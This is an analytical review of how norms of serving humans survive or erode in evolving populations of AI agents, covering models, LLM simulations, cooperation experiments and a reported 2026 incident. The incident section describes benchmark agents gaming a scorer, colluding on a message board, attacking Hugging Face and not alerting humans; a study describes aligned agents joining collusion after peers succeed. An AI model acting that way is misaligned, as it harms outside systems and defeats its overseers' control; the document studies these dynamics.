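The population recovers easily from losing a tenth of its enforcers but hardly ever from losing two fifths. A single provider whose instructions govern 40% of agents could therefore end the majority with one mistake, although the population would withstand a steady, low rate of independent errors for millions of years. Changing many agents at once also helps restore the majority, but less than it helps end it. After a collapse, an update that turned 60 of the 100 selfish farms back into enforcers would succeed only about 8% of the time.

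As with drift, the majority's stability may therefore depend mainly on how many groups change independently. Suppose a million farms are split equally among ten constitutions. If each group changes as a unit and wins or loses its plots as a unit, the population behaves like one of ten farms, and a selfish rewrite of one constitution has a 2.6% chance of taking over. If each group still changes as a unit but farms win plots individually, the majority is safer, because a tenth of the population is well below the tipping point and luck matters little among a million farms. Either way, adding copies to an existing group adds little protection against a shared fault.

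### Enforcers that wait until they are common

Unconditional norm enforcers do badly in the long run because they keep sharing and refusing partners after they have become a minority. Chassang's pragmatic enforcers stop doing both when their type is too rare. Their behaviour depends on p, the share of pragmatic enforcers in the population, and three thresholds:

- Below the first threshold, a pragmatic enforcer trades with everyone. At or above it, it trades only with its own type.
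- Below the second threshold, it sends nothing to humans.
- Between the second and third thresholds, it sends a gradually increasing share, which reaches the full amount, s, at the third.

For a numerical check, Chassang sets the thresholds at 50%, 85% and 95%, with s = 0.5. The formulas then give the following growth for each type, along with the beer that humans receive per farm:

| Share of pragmatic enforcers | Sent to humans after each trade | Growth of a pragmatic enforcer | Growth of a selfish farm | Beer for humans per farm |
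|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 25% | 0.675 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A selfish farm does not grow faster than a pragmatic enforcer in any of these cases. Below half, the two types behave identically, so neither has an advantage. Above half, exclusion harms selfish farms more than it harms pragmatic enforcers, which give up part of the resulting advantage by sharing.

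Proposition 4 requires the first threshold to be at least one half, and the second to be at least as high as both the first and 1/(2 − s), the tipping point for unconditional enforcers against selfish agents. If mutation is also rare and symmetric, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half of the time, whatever its size. The proof uses the same step-by-step odds as before. Pragmatic enforcers never grow more slowly than selfish farms, so each step from one pragmatic enforcer to a full population of them has at least even odds, and a lone pragmatic enforcer is at least as likely to take over as a lone selfish farm.

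The guaranteed minimum is half, but in an illustrative calculation with ten farms and the thresholds in the table, the population is pragmatic 99% of the time. A pragmatic mutant has about a 14% chance of taking over a selfish population, while a selfish mutant has about a 0.15% chance of taking over a pragmatic one. The long-run share would fall to half only if agents lost the pragmatic rule about 95 times as often as they acquired it, so the result holds under a moderate bias in mutation but not an extreme one.

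Chassang also ran the calculation with a third type, altruists that share without enforcing anything. This version used 30 farms, replaced 12 of them in each step, and assumed that an enforcer was far more likely to decay into an altruist than to turn selfish directly. As mutation became rare, ordinary enforcers and norm enforcers had little long-run presence, while pragmatic enforcers held up much better. The calculation measured the share of farms that weren't selfish, which includes pragmatic enforcers even when they are sending nothing to humans.

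### What humans receive in the meantime

The main objection to pragmatic enforcement is that the norm survives by suspending the protection of humans, and this happens when selfish agents are numerous and humans may need help most. With the thresholds above, humans get nothing from a population in which 84% of agents are pragmatic enforcers. If people depended on the beer to live, a pause of a few generations could be as bad as a permanent end.

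Chassang replies that an unconditional principle helps no one once selection has eliminated the agents that follow it. A commitment that can be relaxed under pressure may last longer than an absolute one. The paper applies the same reasoning to companies with ethical investment policies and to countries that follow international rules while others ignore them.

A shock that leaves 60% of farms as enforcers makes the trade-off concrete. Under the replicator equation with s = 0.5, these illustrative figures show the beer that humans receive per farm, compared with 0.5 when every farm is an enforcer:

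| Generations after the shock | Unconditional enforcers | Pragmatic enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 4 | almost 0 | 0.50 |

Pragmatic enforcers leave humans much better off if those humans have enough stored to last three generations, but not if they have no stores. As a compromise, pragmatic enforcers could send humans a small amount even when enforcers are uncommon. But when they make up less than half of the population, pragmatic enforcers grow as fast as selfish farms only because the two behave identically. Any gift would therefore put the enforcers at a disadvantage and remove the guarantee in Proposition 4.

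While pragmatic enforcers are rare, their promise to share later has no effect on their growth, so a mutant that drops the promise does just as well. After a long period in the minority, many of the farms that began with the promise may have lost it. The two-type model leaves this out because it has only one kind of selfish farm and one kind of pragmatic enforcer, and pragmatic enforcers always pass the promise on unless a mutation makes the farm fully selfish.

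Pragmatic enforcers also have to know how common they are. In the model they observe p exactly, but real agents would have to estimate it. Selfish agents would gain from convincing enforcers that they were outnumbered, because the enforcers would then stop refusing trades. The estimate could also be wrong without any deception. If agents judged how common their type was by how much others were sharing, a temporary halt in sharing would make their type seem rare, and even a large majority could keep waiting for one another to start again.

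## Simulations in which language-model agents inherit and rewrite their rules

The calculations so far treat mutation as a jump from one fixed type to another. A language-model agent changes by rewriting sentences, so it can soften a principle, merge it with another or forget it. To test the theory under these conditions, Chassang also ran the farming game with a language model making every decision.

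### The simulated economy

Each run has 100 farms and lasts 100 rounds. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes all the decisions. A farm's constitution can hold ten principles of up to 50 words each, and it is the farm's only memory. Planting, trading and expansion work as in the farming game, with these additions:

- Harvests vary. Each farm chooses between two types of seed. Five colours yield between one and five units, in an order that differs from farm to farm, and rotten seeds yield nothing.
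- Farms choose what share of their beer to send to humans in steps of ten percentage points.
- Every agent revises its constitution at the end of each round, and then 40 farms die and are up for replacement.

The revision has two parts. First, with a 25% chance, the model picks one of the ten slots at random, whether empty or filled, and writes a new principle there using only the farm's latest round. Then the model edits every farm's whole constitution. It is prompted to keep existing principles unless it can merge them without losing information, and to add new observations, especially about seeds. Farms therefore have a good reason to keep editing, and what they learn about seeds takes up the same ten slots as their commitments to humans.

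Chassang chose high replacement and rewriting rates to speed up evolution, because the simulations are expensive. At 40 replacements a round, 100 rounds amount to about 40 generations.

### Four starting constitutions

All 100 farms in a run start with the same constitution. Chassang tested four, with ten runs each:

- **Altruists** send at least half of their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. They trade with everyone, like the lenient agents in the theory.
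- **Enforcers** do the same, but refuse partners that don't commit to sending humans at least 40%.
- **Norm enforcers** also refuse partners that aren't selective about their own partners, or that don't require the same selectivity of others.
- **Pragmatic enforcers** have the norm enforcers' trading rules, but send half of their beer to humans only if their partner commits to sharing, and 30% otherwise. They also learn what share of all beer went to humans in the previous round. If it was below 40%, they require only that a partner send humans something.

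The table shows averages over the ten runs, with beer totalled over all 100 rounds:

| | Altruist | Enforcer | Norm enforcer | Pragmatic enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment share | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Beer sent to humans | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| Beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
| Trades completed | 99% | 92% | 76% | 77% |

Chassang doesn't formally define the alignment share, but the figures match the beer sent to humans divided by the beer produced. For altruists, that is 2,371 / 17,016, or 13.9%. Because the share measures beer rather than aligned farms, an average of 14% could mean that a little over a quarter of farms send half of their beer and the rest send none, or that every farm sends a seventh. If every farm just met the starting commitment, the alignment share would be 50%. Even the pragmatic enforcers averaged only about two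 thirds of that.

Enforcement helped humans, but the self-referring rule added little. Norm enforcers had a higher alignment share than ordinary enforcers (p = 0.059), but they refused so many trades that humans received almost the same amount of beer as with ordinary enforcers (p = 0.86). Pragmatic enforcers completed about as many trades as norm enforcers but sent humans about 25% more beer, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05).

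None of the starting constitutions lasted. Between rounds 80 and 100, the alignment share was about 6% across the first three groups. The share also fell among pragmatic enforcers, but it stayed higher than in the other groups throughout.

Chassang repeated the experiment with two weaker models, giving them a summary of each partner's constitution because they had trouble interpreting the full text. The alignment shares were similar:

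| Model | Runs per constitution | Altruist | Enforcer | Norm enforcer | Pragmatic enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 10 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 16.9% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| gpt-5-mini, rewriting any slot | 1 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 30.2% | 42.1% |
| gpt-5-mini, rewriting only filled slots | 1 | 19.1% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 39.9% |

Pragmatic enforcers came first and altruists last in every version. The other two swapped places in one of the single runs, so their ranking is less certain.

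### How the rules wore away

The farms became selfish gradually. Even late in the runs, many constitutions still contained some language about humans or a partial sharing rule, but commitments weakened, became conditional, or gave way to principles about growth and seeds. Chassang compares this to a company whose charter still mentions the public interest while its managers make one profitable adjustment after another.

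The editing prompt probably contributed to this. A farm revising its constitution sees its latest harvest, its trades, how it divided its beer and how many new farms it won, but not what happened to the humans. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes the general risk that, if the selection step omits relevant constraints, an agent can keep updates whose safety assumptions don't hold in new situations.

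Random rewriting alone could also explain much of the decline. The rewrite falls on the slot holding the sharing principle in 2.5% of rounds. Suppose that a farm sends humans nothing once it loses that principle, and that all farms grow equally fast. The alignment share would then average about 18% over the run and about 5% in rounds 80 to 100, close to what Chassang measured for altruists. If selfish farms also grew twice as fast, the average over the run would be about 5%. The measured 13.9% lies between these two averages, which fits with farms gradually sharing less instead of stopping at once. The single runs with gpt-5-mini cast some doubt on this calculation, because rewriting only filled slots makes a short constitution more likely to lose its sharing principle, yet the altruists' alignment share was no lower.

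### How far the results fit the theory

The four constitutions ranked as the theory would suggest. Norm enforcers also stayed aligned for longer than ordinary enforcers and then collapsed more steeply, as expected of a population with a tipping point. Their eventual failure doesn't contradict their evolutionary stability, since these farms rewrote their rules constantly. In each round, the random rewrite has a 7.5% chance of altering at least one of a norm enforcer's three social principles, or about 18% per generation. In the earlier illustration, a majority of enforcers had no lasting equilibrium once mutation exceeded about 11.5%. The comparison is rough, since a farm that loses one of these principles isn't necessarily selfish, but it suggests that the simulation was a very harsh test.

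The order in which the rules decayed is harder to reconcile with the theory, in which refusal fades first and selfish agents spread afterwards. In the simulation, farms were still refusing many trades at the end, when they were sending humans very little. This combination leaves humans with a small fraction of a smaller output.

The simulated pragmatic enforcers also differ from those in the theory. They send 30% even when their partner doesn't share, whereas the proof of long-run success assumes they send nothing while they are rare. Chassang takes their decline as support for the concern that principles are easier to lose than to regain.

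Some of the differences between constitutions may come from wording rather than enforcement. The altruist constitution mentions sending beer to humans once, the two unconditional enforcement constitutions twice, and the pragmatic one three times. A farm that loses its sharing principle could still infer from the remaining text that it ought to share. The Qwen3-8B runs are consistent with this explanation, because farms completed between 84% and 86% of trades under all four constitutions. Enforcers therefore refused hardly more trades than altruists did, yet had a much higher alignment share. They may have refused different partners, which the totals don't show. Testing a constitution that repeated the sharing rule three times but never had farms refuse trades would separate the two explanations.

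The simulation also leaves open the central question about an early majority. Every run started with 100 farms of one type, so the results don't show whether a majority of 60% or 80% would have held, or where the tipping point is. Selfish behaviour arose only when farms rewrote their own rules, so no farm had to deal with an outsider that arrived with a selfish constitution. Chassang didn't vary the 25% rewriting rate, and a population that revised its principles once a year might behave quite differently.

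### Separating selection from biased rewriting

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used a control group to distinguish the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

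Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of three conditions ten times:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer led to a fine of 500. An agent therefore had to be right more than 80% of the time to make money.
- In the token market, wrong answers carried no fine, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. An agent that used more than 100 tokens per answer lost money.
- In the neutral condition there was no money. Two random agents disappeared each round, and reworded copies of random agents' prompts replaced them.

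| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the token market, prompts that told the agent to answer without showing its work spread because they cost less. The market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, but accuracy collapsed because models that write out fewer steps make more arithmetic mistakes. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. The agents couldn't have planned any of this, because they never learned the payment rules or how well they had done.

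The neutral condition is the kind of control that Chassang's simulation lacks. Accuracy in that condition rose by 29 percentage points without any selection, about half as much as in the accuracy market. With only ten runs, the rise isn't statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting model may have tended to write longer, more careful prompts anyway. In the token market, selection overcame any such tendency. A similar control for the farming game would give new plots to farms at random, regardless of what they invested.

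The experiment is simple, with a single model and no interaction between agents, and accurate arithmetic is not the same as concern for humans. But it shows a way for a norm to disappear that the two-type models leave out. If agents that take more care with human interests also tend to use more tokens, a market that favors cheaper agents could select against that care without anyone intending it.

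Selection can also strengthen a norm by directly rewarding agents that follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system by Li and colleagues (2024) in which agents that conform better to social norms are more likely to reproduce, and the norms gradually stabilise. This resembles the case in which humans reward alignment, and it works only while someone keeps measuring conformity.

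### What happens from different starting mixes

Other experiments do vary the starting population, but in games where agents cooperate to benefit one another, not outsiders. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles.

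The populations had 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. More successful attitudes were more likely to spread to new agents, and each run continued until a single attitude had taken over. There was no mutation. Some runs started with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. In some conditions, each move also had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite. The table shows how often aggression took over in 500 runs with the plainest prompt:

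| Model | Four aggressive agents of 12 | Eight aggressive agents of 12 | Eight of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| If chance alone decided | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, an aggressive majority of two thirds usually lost. With this prompt, each model's cooperative strategies earned more than its aggressive ones against every kind of opponent, so cooperation could spread without first reaching a tipping point. In the starting population with eight aggressive Claude agents, a cooperative agent would earn about 2.2 points per round and an aggressive one about 1.3 (an illustrative calculation from the payoffs Zúñiga Bolívar reports).

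Other prompts do produce a tipping point. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote strategies for a disguised version of the game, such as a trade negotiation, its aggressive strategies earned 1.29 against one another, while its cooperative strategies earned 0.99 against the aggressive ones. If the neutral agents are left out, the reported payoffs imply that cooperation spreads only when it starts above about 28% of the population. The runs with eight aggressive agents started close to this threshold, and aggression took over in 65% of them, almost exactly the share that chance alone would produce.

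Asking the models to criticise and improve their strategies also helped aggression. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggression won 59% of the runs that started with eight aggressive agents, up from 12% without self-criticism. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), the study that Zúñiga Bolívar extends, had already found that self-criticism improved aggressive strategies but had little effect on the others. So cooperation may lose some of its early advantage when agents revise their own strategies.

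Zúñiga Bolívar did not run the reverse case, with eight cooperative agents and two aggressive ones. Even if that majority proved secure, the result might not apply to a norm that benefits outsiders.

### Larger groups and lower mutation rates

Cooperation did much worse in an experiment with large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be either collective or selfish. The models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) had written their strategies in advance. After each generation of games, every user compared results with a random other user and was more likely to copy that user's setup if it had earned more. The model and the attitude each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random per generation. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and there were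 100 runs for each combination of game and group size.

Willis and colleagues used three games. In the public goods game, the group doubles whatever its members contribute and divides it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gains if at least half of the group contributes. In the common resource game, players harvest a shared stock that can run out. Total earnings are on a scale from 0% (the worst possible result for the group) to 100% (the best):

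| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a player that contributes one unit gets half a unit back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players see how many others cooperated in the last round but not who, so they can't refuse or punish a particular free-rider. Some small groups consist entirely of collective agents by chance and do well enough to attract imitators. A low mutation rate therefore doesn't protect a norm by itself, because selection still removes the norm if agents can't single out violators. This is consistent with the basic model without enforcement.

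The two experiments seem to support opposite conclusions, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the way strategies spread explains the difference. Another plausible reason is that a strategy in a two-player game can retaliate against the agent that defected, whereas retaliation in a group of 64 would hurt everyone.

Willis and colleagues also tested fixed mixtures of collective and selfish strategies, from 0% to 100% collective. In the public goods game, earnings for Claude and GPT dropped sharply when the collective share fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every member had selfish instructions, because its selfish strategies cooperated more in every round but the last. But in the common resource game with 64 players, even an entirely collective Gemini group reached only about 50%. The share of agents with good instructions is therefore a poor guide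 to how a population will behave, because different models act differently on the same instruction.

### Differences between models and between runs

Researchers saw such differences in the first experiments of this kind. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donation game for 12 rounds. A donor could give up some of its resources, and the recipient got twice that amount. Donors knew something about how recipients had treated others, and no two agents met twice, so an agent could gain from generosity only through its reputation. The richest half survived to the next generation, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. The experiment ran for ten generations.

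Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned considerably more than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than those of GPT-4o agents. Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free-riders, which included considering how a recipient's past recipients had behaved. They earned still more when Vallinder and Hughes let them pay to punish others, but this option didn't help the other two models. GPT-4o agents became less trusting over the generations.

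These models are now old, and later studies have not consistently ranked developers the same way. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which ran evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, likewise found OpenAI's models forgiving and Gemini more likely to exploit agents that cooperated too much. The design of the donation game also makes it hard to attribute the changes to selection. Vallinder and Hughes told agents that the best-performing half would survive, so agents could plan for it, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the study did not control for bias in how new agents wrote their strategies.

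Runs of the donation game with the same model could also turn out differently depending on the strategies the first generation happened to write. This is mildly encouraging for an early majority, since it suggests that starting conditions can matter for at least ten generations. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) gives a reason for caution about longer periods. Its agents copied one another's punishment strategies, and when two strategies earned the same, the agents kept switching between them. This looks like the neutral drift that lets enforcement fade in the theory.

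How agents learn may also matter. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared all-altruist, all-selfish and evenly mixed societies that shared a resource such as a lake. All-altruist societies did best in harsh conditions, and mixed societies did better when resources were plentiful. The agents adjusted to what they had seen but did not copy one another's strategies outright, and the study suggests that this kept them closer to their initial norm.

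## How small minorities can turn a population by persuasion

In the farming game, a selfish type spreads only when farms die and selfish ones win the vacant plots. But agents can also copy one another's behaviour directly, which can change a population much faster because no agent has to die or reproduce. If operators replace 1% of their agents each day, then even if every new agent is selfish, the new agents will take at least 69 days to make up half of the population. Agents that read one another's messages could all change in an afternoon, while each kept the same operator, model and written constitution.

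Persuasion also weakens enforcement, an effect the farming game leaves out. Enforcers in the game refuse to trade with violators and are never persuaded by them. If a violator can persuade an enforcer, an agent that would have refused violators accepts them instead.

### How committed agents lower the tipping point

In a simple threshold model, agents follow one of two conventions, A or B, which serve them equally well. In each round, every agent looks at three random agents and adopts whichever convention at least two of them follow. If a share p of the population follows B in one round, the share in the next round is 3p² − 2p³. The tipping point is 50%. If 40% of agents start with B, the share falls to 35%, then 28%, then 20%, and B soon disappears.

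Now suppose that a fraction C of the population is committed to B, so that these agents follow it whatever they see. The others copy as before, and the share of B in the next round is

C + (1 − C)(3p² − 2p³)

This share stops changing when p = 1 or when p − 2p² = C/(1 − C). Since p − 2p² is at most 1/8, the population can settle only at 100% B if C is above 1/9 (about 11%). The table gives illustrative values for smaller and larger groups.

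| Share committed to B | Where B settles if only committed agents start with it | Share of B needed to tip the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 6% | 44% |
| 10% | 17% | 33% |
| 12% | 100% | No more than the committed 12% |

When 12% of agents start with B, B therefore dies out if they are willing to change their minds, but they convert everyone else if they never do.

The conversion can be hard to see coming. With 12% of the population committed to B, B's share stays between 20% and 30% for about a dozen rounds and doesn't pass half until round 25. By round 30 it has reached 98%. With 20% committed, B has a majority after four rounds.

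Agents that consult more peers are harder to turn. If each agent follows the majority of five others instead of three, the critical size of the committed group rises from 11% to about 16.5%. With 11 others, it is about 24%.

Committed agents can also protect the established convention. If 20% of agents are committed to the established convention A and 15% to its rival B, B settles at about 26%. Without the agents committed to A, B would take over completely. An aligned majority's resistance to persuasion may therefore depend less on its size than on how many of its members would keep to the norm if most of the agents around them had dropped it.

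The model treats the two conventions alike, which makes a norm that slows agents' growth look more stable than it probably is. An agent might give up such a norm after seeing a single violator do well. If one violator among the three is enough, violators who start at 1% of the population become a majority in four rounds, even if none of them is committed.

### The critical mass among people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the effect of committed minorities on 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players worked in random pairs. Both saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices and weren't told how large the group was. Every group soon settled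 on one name.

The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. They ran five trials, each with one group that had less than 25% confederates and another that had at least 25%. Confederates failed in every group where they made up 21% or less, and by the final round only 6% of the other players, on average, used their name. They succeeded in every group where they made up 25% or more. With 25% to 27%, they won over 72% to 100% of the others. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

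Centola and colleagues predicted the tipping point with a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most in their recent interactions. Players' choices fitted a memory of about 12 interactions, for which the model predicts a tipping point of 24.3% in a large population. The copying rule above gives almost the same figure for a memory of 12 if agents break ties at random.

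Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal number. In their model, the critical mass is smaller for people with short memories, and it stays well below half even for people who remember more than 100 interactions. Earlier theoretical work predicted 10%, while researchers who studied women in corporate leadership suggested 30% to 40%. The players in the experiment also had nothing at stake except agreement. No name was better than another, so they had no reason to defend the old one once it stopped helping them agree.

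### Critical mass among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language-model agents. Paired agents each chose the letter Q or M, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Their prompts included their last few interactions but didn't mention that they belonged to a population.

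Populations that started with no convention settled on one without central direction. The four models had no clear preference between the letters Q and M at the start, yet their populations favoured M. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, but all 40 of their populations ended up using it. The bias came from how agents reacted to experience. After two failed matches, a Llama 3.1 agent that had last chosen Q switched to M 85% of the time, while one that had last chosen M switched to Q only 45% of the time. Successful matches on M became more common, and agents nearly always repeated a choice that had just succeeded.

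Ashery and colleagues then started populations with everyone on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the consensus:

| Model | Agents | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

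The critical mass ranged from zero to two thirds of the population. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents present, while Llama 2 agents gave up M only when committed agents outnumbered them. The starting majority was 100% or close to it in every case, but a population's resistance to persuasion depended on both the model and the convention.

These numbers probably don't carry over to current models, since all four models tested date from 2023 or 2024. Each result also comes from ten runs or fewer, and changing the prompt or the length of memory could shift the thresholds. The most useful finding for an early majority is probably that testing agents individually didn't reveal the population's bias. A developer could find that every agent follows a norm when tested alone, and still release a population that drifts away from it. It is unknown whether respect for human interests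 would behave like M or like Q. Training that strongly favours it could make it a robust convention, but agents would have to give something up to follow it, which wasn't true of the letters.

### When agents see that deviance pays

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied a choice that is closer to breaking a norm. Eight agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B decided at the same time whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. Each game lasted three rounds, and after each round every agent saw what all the others had done and earned.

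Before the games, Han and colleagues trained some copies of the model not to collude, using two common methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. When collusion needed four participants, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at the outset, compared with 57.1% of those trained with DPO and 35.7% of those trained with GRPO.

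Whether collusion spread in later rounds depended on how many colluders were needed. When two or four were enough, early success encouraged the others, and collusion rose even among the trained agents. When six or all eight had to take part, early attempts usually failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. In one game among GRPO-trained agents with a threshold of four, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The three that held back at first had reasoned that this was the safest choice, and at least two of them began colluding after seeing how many others had gained.

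The trained agents' weaker inclination to collude mattered mainly because it affected the first round. If agents decided independently, the first attempt would succeed 98% of the time among untrained agents, 78% after DPO and 31% after GRPO, based on their opening rates of collusion. These illustrative calculations suggest why a moderate difference in the starting mix can produce opposite outcomes. Once a group had succeeded, the other agents had evidence that collusion worked, and their training did little to stop them from colluding.

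Enforcement raises the number of agents needed for deviance to succeed. An agent that stops sharing with humans normally gains even if no other agent does the same, so its threshold is one. In the farming game, however, selfish farms facing enforcers that share half of their beer grow faster only once they make up more than a third of the population. In the experiment, attempts at deviance that needed many participants died out.

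In a second game that Han and colleagues ran, the majority influenced the minority instead. Eight agents negotiated a number over six rounds, some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. Agents broke with their assigned role more often in lopsided groups, such as seven against one, than in balanced ones, and those on the smaller side were especially likely to do so. This gives some support to the idea that an early majority can absorb a few dissenters. However, the dissenters weren't strictly committed, and agents sometimes abandoned the larger side too.

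Agents can also lose good habits through their own experience, without any influence from peers. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues gave single agents easy maths problems, which they could solve without a calculation tool, and then hard ones, for which the tool often helped. An agent trained with GRPO used the tool on 57% of hard problems if it had seen no easy ones first, but on only 17% after five easy ones. During a quiet period, a population might therefore drop a safeguard that takes extra effort, simply because each agent has learned that it can do without it.

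### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed agents influencing one another on a much larger scale, in a setting not designed to study norms. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and meant them to work in isolation. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's targets are impossible to exploit in the way the tasks require. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and some found one another and began to communicate.

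Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. The main board had 53 agents posting three hours after its first message and 76 after six hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

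About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. On 11 July, when one agent reported a first success and another reproduced it, participation jumped from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% of the 533 active in that period. The overall figure of 700 out of 1,200 understates how readily the attack spread, because at least 450 of the 500 or so agents that never joined weren't active on the board at the time.

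Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the reasons that 100 participants gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined in the busiest hour, and most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
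| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't check this classification carefully, but it suggests that most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for a goal they already had. Social motives were less common, but common enough to matter. Some agents wrote about helping "the collective", and some agreed to experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks. One of them promised to take part, then tried to delay, and gave in when another agent pressed it to keep its word.

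Agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One explained why it continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided on ethical grounds not to change Hugging Face's systems but kept using its access. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did, because they either didn't see it as their job or saw no easy way to do it.

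An agent that refuses to take part in an attack leaves it just as attractive to other agents, so refusing is different from enforcing a norm. In the one clear case where an objection worked, an agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board for consent, another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it. The agents also developed rules for sharing infrastructure, with named owners and the right to put work on hold. They often followed these rules, so they were able to restrain one another, but they rarely did so to protect anyone outside the group.

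Humans didn't step in early either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to activity that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 6 July, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the software the agents had been using to communicate, which erased the old messages. By 8 July, a new set of agents had found ways to communicate through it again.

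### Persuasion or shared training

The rapid rise on 11 July resembles a tipping point, but it doesn't show that agents persuaded one another to abandon a norm. News of a success would have produced the same jump if all the agents were already willing to attack and were waiting for something that worked. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know what each agent would have done if it had learned of the method but not that others were using it.

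Shared dispositions are a plausible explanation because about 95% of the agents involved ran on one model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), that model was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) says that, by the company's account, the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the incident. Copies of one model can change together, and many of these copies may have changed before they met.

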